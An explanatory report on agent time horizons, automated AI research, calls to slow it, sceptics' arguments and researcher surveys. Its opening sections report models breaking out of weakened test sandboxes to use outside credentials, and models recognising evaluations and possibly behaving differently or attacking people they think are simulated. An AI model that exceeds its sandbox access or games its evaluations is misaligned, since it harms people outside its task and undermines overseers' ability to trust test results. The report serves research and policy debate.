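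All of these incidents took place in security tests, where the agent's job is to break into something, so they are weak evidence about how often an agent fixing ordinary software would attack strangers. But they show that a capable agent can stray far outside its task without anyone telling it to.

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk security tests, and it resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of test runs. Two months is fast for a government body, but at the latest reported rate, time horizons grow by nearly half in that time, and AISI was only fixing its own tests.

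### Better results from models that suspect a test

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, behaved much better than Mythos 5 on one measure. This is evidence against the view that danger grows with every new model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws, so developers can evidently reduce at least one kind of overreach while making a model more capable.

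A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's figure is lower because it measures something narrower. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. Anthropic found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether the behaviour gets better or worse.

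A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well in order to pass, which would make the 3.1% too optimistic. Or it might attack people because it believes they are simulated, as Mythos 5's reasoning suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. This recommendation doesn't settle how far testers should trust good behaviour.

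### Calls for a slowdown

Chan and colleagues don't ask for an immediate halt. They want governments to be able to slow AI research down, and to have the means ready in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal lawmaking. Their recommendations fall under three headings:

- **Visibility.** Companies would report to governments and auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, and any incidents involving internal systems. Independent inspectors might work inside some companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.
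- **Control.** Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, require safety measures before a company continues, and prepare ways to pause particular research work in data centres. They could also fund methods for checking that other countries keep to an agreement.
- **Adaptation.** Governments would write emergency plans, pay for medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and make sure their own use of AI stays within the law.

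The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Pachocki is leading OpenAI's effort to build a fully automated researcher, yet he has put his name to a warning that automating research could cause people to lose control of AI. His support makes it harder to dismiss the risk as a worry of people who don't know how the systems work.

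But the list doesn't show how common these views are, because people who disagreed had no reason to join it. An employee's signature also doesn't commit their company to anything. Most of the recommendations are measures that policymakers "should consider", so people who would disagree about an actual law can still support them.

Chan and colleagues' proposals would give governments a say in when to slow down, a decision that OpenAI's commitment leaves to the company. A company ahead of its rivals has a strong reason to judge its own safeguards adequate.

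### The replies

The most common practical objection is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, because automating research would give them a major advantage. The same is true of countries. Chan and colleagues accept that this pressure exists, so they want ways to verify that everyone is keeping to an agreement. They also warn that, under badly designed rules, a government could abuse the power to slow research by holding back every company except one it favours.

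Slowing down also delays benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. A ten-year delay may mean a cure comes too late for people who are ill now. But a slower pace would still deliver most of these benefits eventually, while people who lost control of AI might never regain it. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely people are to lose control.

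Anthropic judges the present risk to be low. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment the company knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe, widespread misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

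In September, Anthropic said it had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because the security incidents had made it less certain. METR staff reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

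A low risk rating for today's models is a good reason to keep using them, but it is a weaker objection to Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for later models while the risk is still low. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) tentatively accepts that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, but rejects Anthropic's decision that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

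## The view that long-task results are overread

Some researchers accept that agents finish long tasks but think people draw the wrong conclusions from it. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have studied AI agents at Princeton University, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry. None of them denies the progress. Marcus calls Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, "a real advance", and Narayanan says of himself and Kapoor, "We're not AI skeptics."

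Critics object to what people infer from results like METR's. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace entire departments. METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could take over. Some of METR's own staff share the objection. Thompson's *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works there, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

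Sceptics make three separate arguments. The first is that an agent that fails half its attempts is too unreliable to work unattended. The second is that organisations adopt technology slowly, whatever it can do, so companies would need time to reorganise around even perfectly reliable agents. The third is that completing a task is only part of delivering a product, because people still have to decide what to build, check the result and get it to users.

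### Failing half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the alarm over METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that the model had "broken" the chart by solving practically all of METR's tasks. Marcus answered that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He considers reliability the key problem of generative AI, and a 50% threshold doesn't address it.

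METR (2026) similarly warns, in a note on the limits of its measure, that a 50% horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task to an agent. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are damaging and hard to detect. A crude extrapolation from the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 98% horizon of roughly one minute, which shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

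The usual reply is that reliability rises along with the horizon. In the formula in METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions, every horizon grows by the same factor if β, the steepness of the curve, stays the same. An agent's 98% horizon would then grow tenfold when its 50% horizon does. Even Nathan Witkin, who criticises METR's method in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, grants that models have improved at a similar rate at 80% success.

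But β fell between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. GPT-5's curve gives a 98% horizon of about one minute, as Opus 4.6's does, although GPT-5's 50% horizon was much shorter. The two models took different versions of METR's test, so the comparison is rough. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* also noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons used to move together and then diverged.

People fail too, so 98% may be an unfair standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks on which a model succeeds more often than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon took 6.8 months to double over the same period. However, METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, so their success rate probably understates how reliable an employee would be.

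A buyer also needs to know whether an agent fails consistently on certain tasks or unpredictably on any of them, and an average success rate doesn't show this. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote transcript, Narayanan imagines an agent that scores 70%. If it succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, a company could use it for those. If it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, it would be "pretty useless" to deploy.

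Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in the benchmarks GAIA, which tests web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. For each task they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. An agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the others scores 1, while one with a 70% chance of success on every task scores 0.16. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked agents how confident they were.

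Accuracy rose sharply over those two years, but according to Narayanan, overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents did get better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

Neither benchmark contains software projects that last days, and the researchers tried only one scaffold on each, so the results may not apply to the long tasks in METR's set. GPT-5 looked more consistent on METR's tasks, where it mostly passed a given task every time or failed it every time, but that consistency is useful only to someone who can tell in advance which tasks it will pass.

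Data from real work also suggest that agents are less dependable than the chart implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measured results, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

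A better answer to Marcus is that an agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful if someone checks its work. A commenter on his essay points out that a developer can run the agent, keep the successes and discard the rest, while a company that sends the output straight to customers might need a success rate of 95% to 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues agree that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person approves the output.

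Rebuilding gotree cost so much less with an agent than with an engineer that a company could throw away half of such attempts and still save money. But gotree came with thousands of automatic tests to check the result. If an engineer has to read all the code to find a subtle mistake, checking may cost as much as doing the work. Anyone who makes this reply also concedes that a person has to stay involved, which is most of the reliability argument.

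Events in 2026 did weaken the older idea that agents inevitably get stuck or confused on long jobs. In May, Google said a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. An article in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Narayanan and Kapoor run, objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google hadn't defined human intervention, and that simple operating systems are common student projects. But it accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

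### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species whose intelligence will remake society by itself.

In his keynote, Narayanan divides the path from a capability to its economic effects into four stages. Models improve, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations restructure. In software, better models led to coding agents, and programmers then moved from casual prompting to more disciplined methods. He thinks the final stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

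Narayanan's main precedent is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories distributed power from one large engine through gears and belts. Owners first swapped the engine for an electric generator and gained little. The benefits came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took 40 years. He expects companies that treat agents as drop-in replacements for employees to be disappointed in the same way.

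This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Many people found GPT-5 disappointing in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers that if this was why they now agreed with the view, they might have misunderstood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects, and they want people to work on that bottleneck. For example, if clinical trials delay new medicines, researchers and regulators should look for ways to make trials faster.

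Individual adoption has been quick. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. So the argument now depends on the last stage, where the factory analogy may be misleading. Factory owners had to tear out machinery, whereas a software company can change its procedures in months, perhaps with help from the agents themselves. Hospitals and courts have much less freedom to change theirs.

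Narayanan doesn't treat full automation as inevitable. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan argue that too much research now aims at replacing teams of people, and that developers could put more effort into AI that makes those teams more capable. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that adoption is slow and that agents' reliability lags behind their capability, but says that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

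Slow adoption does not protect against misuse. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for staying calm about misuse depends on whether society can build up its defences in time. Slow adoption also would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during security tests.

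### Finished tasks and finished products

Narayanan splits software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for it. He estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work. If agents did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a project would go only 1.5 times faster.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested whether the gains from AI coding tools shrink on the way to a finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside a programmer, then agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that fewer people in the comparison group would already be using AI. Commits,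 which are saved bundles of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete and by 180% with all three kinds of tool, but the increase was smaller at each later stage on the way to a product.

| Output per developer, with all three kinds of tool | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
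| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If code C and human effort H had equal weight, output Y would be

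Y = (½·C^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any such stage has a ceiling as long as human effort stays the same.

The extra software has also attracted few extra users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. The apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for many of the benefits.

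He and colleagues studied a single company in more detail. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

Not all of that increase necessarily came from AI. Developers started using the tools in different months, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They found a gain of about 1.5 times. The gain was about 12% at first, grew with use, and was much larger in newer code than in old code. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, perhaps through better models or automated review, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused.

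The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat. But a reversal happens only after someone notices a mistake, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

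Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code grew from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so spending per pull request grew more than tenfold. Even $856 is small next to a programmer's salary, so the company may still benefit financially, but the study did not measure revenue or profit. He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company had many new projects and did not limit AI spending.

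Agents could in principle take over the reviewing too, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study outside the company, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more AI-written code.

The two productivity studies are strong evidence against the claim that AI doesn't help real programmers. In 2025 sceptics could cite a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, but The Star reports that METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20%. The argument about bottlenecks is much better supported, because both studies found that more code created more work for people or reached few new users. But most of this evidence concerns agents that work with a programmer, and the results may differ for agents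 that finish week-long projects alone.

### Research that needs no customers

None of this would stop a frontier lab from using agents on its own research, since it doesn't have to persuade hospitals to reorganise or find users for an app. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the New York Times that the most likely route to an intelligence explosion is the full automation of AI research. His colleagues' estimates of the chance that one starts in 2026 range from under 1% to about 10%.

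Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but thinks people conflate four things: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. A system might build its successor by trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that work, which would make models faster and cheaper without making them more creative. Even a brilliant model would have to wait for outside processes such as clinical trials.

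This is a good argument against predictions that a breakthrough in a lab would put everyone out of work within months, but a weaker one against Chan and colleagues, whose main fear is that people will lose control of the systems inside the lab. Narayanan himself says the normal-technology account holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improving AI, so the account can't be evidence that no discontinuity will come.

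Events in 2026 have made that exception harder to dismiss. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably drove much of the faster progress at Anthropic, though it has no decisive evidence. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that agents can do open-ended research yet, because expert reviewers rejected the papers agents wrote in the team's first test. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models to get early warning if that changes.

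## Which researchers hold which view

The three views overlap, so it is hard to count how many researchers hold each one. A researcher can build agents for a living, fear what they may do and still think people infer too much from METR's chart. The interviews by Field and colleagues are the most detailed record of how individual researchers combine these beliefs. Larger polls reach thousands of people but reveal less about their reasons.

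### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants by searching for papers using terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. They found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking earlier participants to recommend people who might disagree with their views. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, and four used to work at one. Nine were at universities, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

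The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Field then read the transcripts, tagged ideas that kept coming up and grouped the tags into themes. To sort people into categories for the paper's charts, the researchers gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and let it answer "unsure".

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would advance faster than society's ability to understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. A few others, mostly academics, thought it was possible but worried little about it.

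Many of the researchers who worried about automated research doubted that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to be sceptical of explosive growth, and the constraint they discussed most often was computing power. All but five participants named automated research as a top risk, so at least 11 held both views.

Being worried didn't lead participants to support bans either. They were split on red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One former lab researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A researcher at a frontier lab thought any threshold people set now would look silly later, because AI might pass it without much happening. Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company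 has automated its research.

### The split between labs and universities

Most participants at frontier labs saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Every participant from a frontier lab said colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI, often with encouragement from their leaders, while academics had often given it little thought.

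There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A researcher at a frontier lab disagreed that self-improvement would one day suddenly start working, because he thought it was already happening gradually.

The participants gave four explanations for the split. The first was closeness to the work. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs remember the objections of two and four years ago and have seen them proved wrong. This gap in experience has probably grown since the interviews. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Few university researchers can watch agents work on that scale.

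Lab researchers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier labs, which would produce a split in views even if working at a lab never changed anyone's mind.

More sceptical participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do, because they answer to investors, whereas academics answer to reviewers. That incentive explains a company's public statements better than it explains these interviews, because the participants were anonymous and were not trying to sell anything. But people who hear confident forecasts at work every day may come to believe them.

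The last explanation was that academic norms make the subject risky to raise. One PhD student said that academics who raise it may be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics feared losing funding. AI has a long history of broken promises, and peer review rewards criticism. A professor described the attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Academics had little reason to think about the question for years, and anonymity can't make up for that, though it should have made them more willing to speak freely.

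These explanations are hard to separate because they mostly predict the same pattern. The four former lab researchers are the most useful comparison, since they had seen the work up close but no longer had an employer to promote. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed. This is slight evidence that closeness to the work doesn't explain everything, but the group is tiny, and people may leave a lab because they already disagree with it. A better test would be to survey the same researchers before and after they joined a lab.

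Views may also differ by country. A professor from China said that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. Several participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative.

### Task length as a milestone

The interviewers asked what evidence would change participants' minds. In four interviews, participants brought up the growth of time horizons, from tasks of one or two hours at the time to projects of 40 hours or more, as a way to track progress towards automated research.

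One researcher at a frontier lab based his plans on the 50% horizon continuing to double about every four months. He assumed that 40 hours was perhaps five doublings away and said that if the trend held, "then you can put it on a calendar". Five doublings would take 20 months, which would put the 40-hour milestone in the spring of 2027. In November 2026 the press was already reporting that the best agents could complete tasks of about a working week, so the milestone seems to have arrived roughly half a year early.

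Its arrival hasn't settled the argument, partly because other participants were waiting for different things. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of error-free code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Agents have since come close to that with gotree in the MirrorCode test.

Participants who doubted that models could have good ideas chose milestones about ideas. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder. One PhD student wanted an AI system to invent a new way of refining models after their initial training and show that it works on a large model. A researcher at a big technology company wanted models to get better at judging whether an idea is good, including in fields they weren't trained on. An agent could have a very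 long time horizon on software tasks without reaching either milestone.

Forecasters don't treat long tasks as decisive either. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the forecasters' estimate of the probability rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects, so they still thought this threefold acceleration was unlikely.

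### How far the interviews can be trusted

The share of all AI researchers who see automated research as a top risk is probably lower than the 20 in 25 found here, because the participants were not a fair sample. Only 14% of the 182 people invited took part, and those who find the subject silly had less reason to spend an hour on it. They were also less likely to have written papers about intelligence explosions, which is why seven of the participants were invited. Some of the professional contacts came from MATS, which trains AI alignment researchers and also funded the study.

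The sample is also small. Even if it had been random, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with anything from about 61% to 91% of researchers. The comparison between labs and universities involves only seven current lab employees and nine academics, so it is better evidence of why people disagree than of how many do. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus.

One person did all the human coding, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have tagged the same passages. Claude's sorting is easier to repeat because the paper includes an example of the instructions, but Field and colleagues don't report checking its answers against a person's.

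Two of the paper's counts also don't match. In the abstract, 17 of 25 people expect more internal-only systems. In the main text, only 20 people gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more nuanced answers. The abstract's broader wording may also cover people who expect labs to sell a weaker version and keep the best one, but adding all six nuanced answers to the ten gives only 16. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure because they give the question and answer categories behind it.

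The other, minor mismatch is that Field and colleagues write in one place that two people dismissed recursive self-improvement and in another that all but one acknowledged it was possible.

### Larger polls

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a much bigger panel, polled between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its experts include industry leaders, economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037.

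The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040 by comparing it with past technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that it will be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so the outcome the experts thought most likely is close to their view, at least on the size of the change. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

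People at a frontier lab expect faster change. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults in August 2026. By 2030, 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Anthropic staff and US adults had similar views on what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories of the labour market. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. This could be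 because closeness to the work shapes people's views, or equally because people inclined to those views chose to work at Anthropic.

The two groups aren't fully comparable. Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, that the 1,334 staff came from every department, so many were not researchers. The 10,980 adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Sacher and colleagues left out the "don't know" answers. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollster repeated the survey with other adults in September, the 39% rose to 44%. All of these figures are still far below 91%.

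The largest survey of published AI researchers dates from autumn 2023. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that researchers from AI Impacts, Oxford and Bonn questioned 2,778 authors from top AI conferences. The best model's time horizon was then a few minutes, so the answers are weak evidence of how researchers view agents that work for days.

### Why the dates differ so much

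The polls give dates from 2028 to the next century, partly because they ask about different things.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Experts | Success on 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 50% chance by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Experts | AI that outperforms top professionals in every desk job, if it comes before 2100 | Median year 2050 |
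| Sacher and colleagues, August 2026 | Anthropic staff | Ability to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 |
| Survey of published authors, autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Survey of published authors, autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

The dates in the first two rows are 20 years apart, although the same panel gave both in the same weeks. The 2050 question has a much stricter standard. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Weakness in a single area would delay the date, however good the system was at programming. A Nobel-level discovery requires excellence in only one field, so a person could answer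 2030 for the discovery and 2050 for the stricter standard without contradiction.

The 2050 date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Since 2050 is the median date under that assumption, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, or half of 80%. The overall chance passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

The 91% figure is the share of staff who think AI will have the ability by 2030, and it doesn't show how sure each of them is. All of them could answer yes even if each thought the chance was 60%.

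Wording affects forecasts even when two questions mean nearly the same thing. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could also take over every occupation. Yet the published authors put the takeover of every occupation 69 years later than machines doing every task better. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of nurses and judges, while "task" makes them think of a test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk of overrepresenting optimists about the field.

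Changing who is surveyed can shift the forecast date almost as much as changing the question. Epoch AI examined forecasters it describes, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who think AI might have horrible consequences. Half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the published authors' date. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This is a reason to take their near-term forecasts seriously, but one year of accuracy is weak evidence that their forecasts for the next fifteen years will be right.

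## Does the time horizon measure what it is taken to measure?

The lab researcher who planned for 40-hour tasks by counting doublings on METR's chart had to assume that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents, that METR knows how long people take, that its tasks resemble real work, and that it fits the right curve to the results. Critics have disputed all four assumptions. METR's researchers have tested most of them and agree with the critics on some points.

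### Whether longer tasks are harder

The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji told MIT Technology Review that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, makes the same objection, pointing out that the time people need to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years, so it isn't clear how long METR should say songwriting takes. METR had given GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes, but Marcus and Davis thought that an equally reasonable choice of word-counting and question-answering tasks could give it 30 seconds or 20 minutes.

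Critics are right that human time doesn't determine difficulty in general, but METR's chart depends only on human time predicting success within one set of tasks. If human time didn't predict success there, an agent would pass long tasks about as often as short ones, and METR's curve would be flat.

METR used this reasoning to decide which other benchmarks should be given a time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats the link between task length and failure as too weak if, for more than half of the models, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At a rate of 1.28, making a task ten times as long would multiply the odds of failure by only 2.3. On METR's own tasks, the same increase in length multiplied the odds by about seven for the average model of the time.

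For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human poorly predicts whether a model will succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites two examples. METR found this on tasks that involve understanding videos, and another team later found it on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI noticed something similar with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. The price of a job should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, but it didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded. Thomas Kwa of METR says he still doesn't know why.

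Raji's objection is therefore a good reason to check whether human time predicts AI success on any new kind of work before giving that work a time horizon. The objection is much weaker for METR's software results, where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts success well overall.

### The human times

Nathan Witkin's main complaint, in Transformer, is about the people METR timed, whom it recruited mostly through its employees' professional contacts. Of the 170 tasks in the original test, 97 came from the HCAST collection, and METR had 286 successful timings for those, or about three per task. It paid people by the hour, plus a bonus for the fastest person on each task. Witkin argues that most of them could earn more by working slowly.

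METR's records suggest that the human completion times are too long. Its staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also compared contractors with its own engineers on problems from its codebase, and the engineers were five to 18 times faster. If a task takes a newcomer five hours and an expert one hour, an agent that completes it saves the expert's employer only one hour of work.

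METR accepts that its human completion times are probably longer than an expert would need, which is why it compares its contractors to new hires. The factor of five to 18 comes from people working on code they already knew, so it is a poor estimate of how much faster a different group of newcomers would be. It does show how much the human time for a task depends on which worker the agent would replace.

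Other choices METR made probably shorten the times. METR leaves out failed attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 29 November 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. According to Kwa, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the average times about 25% longer.

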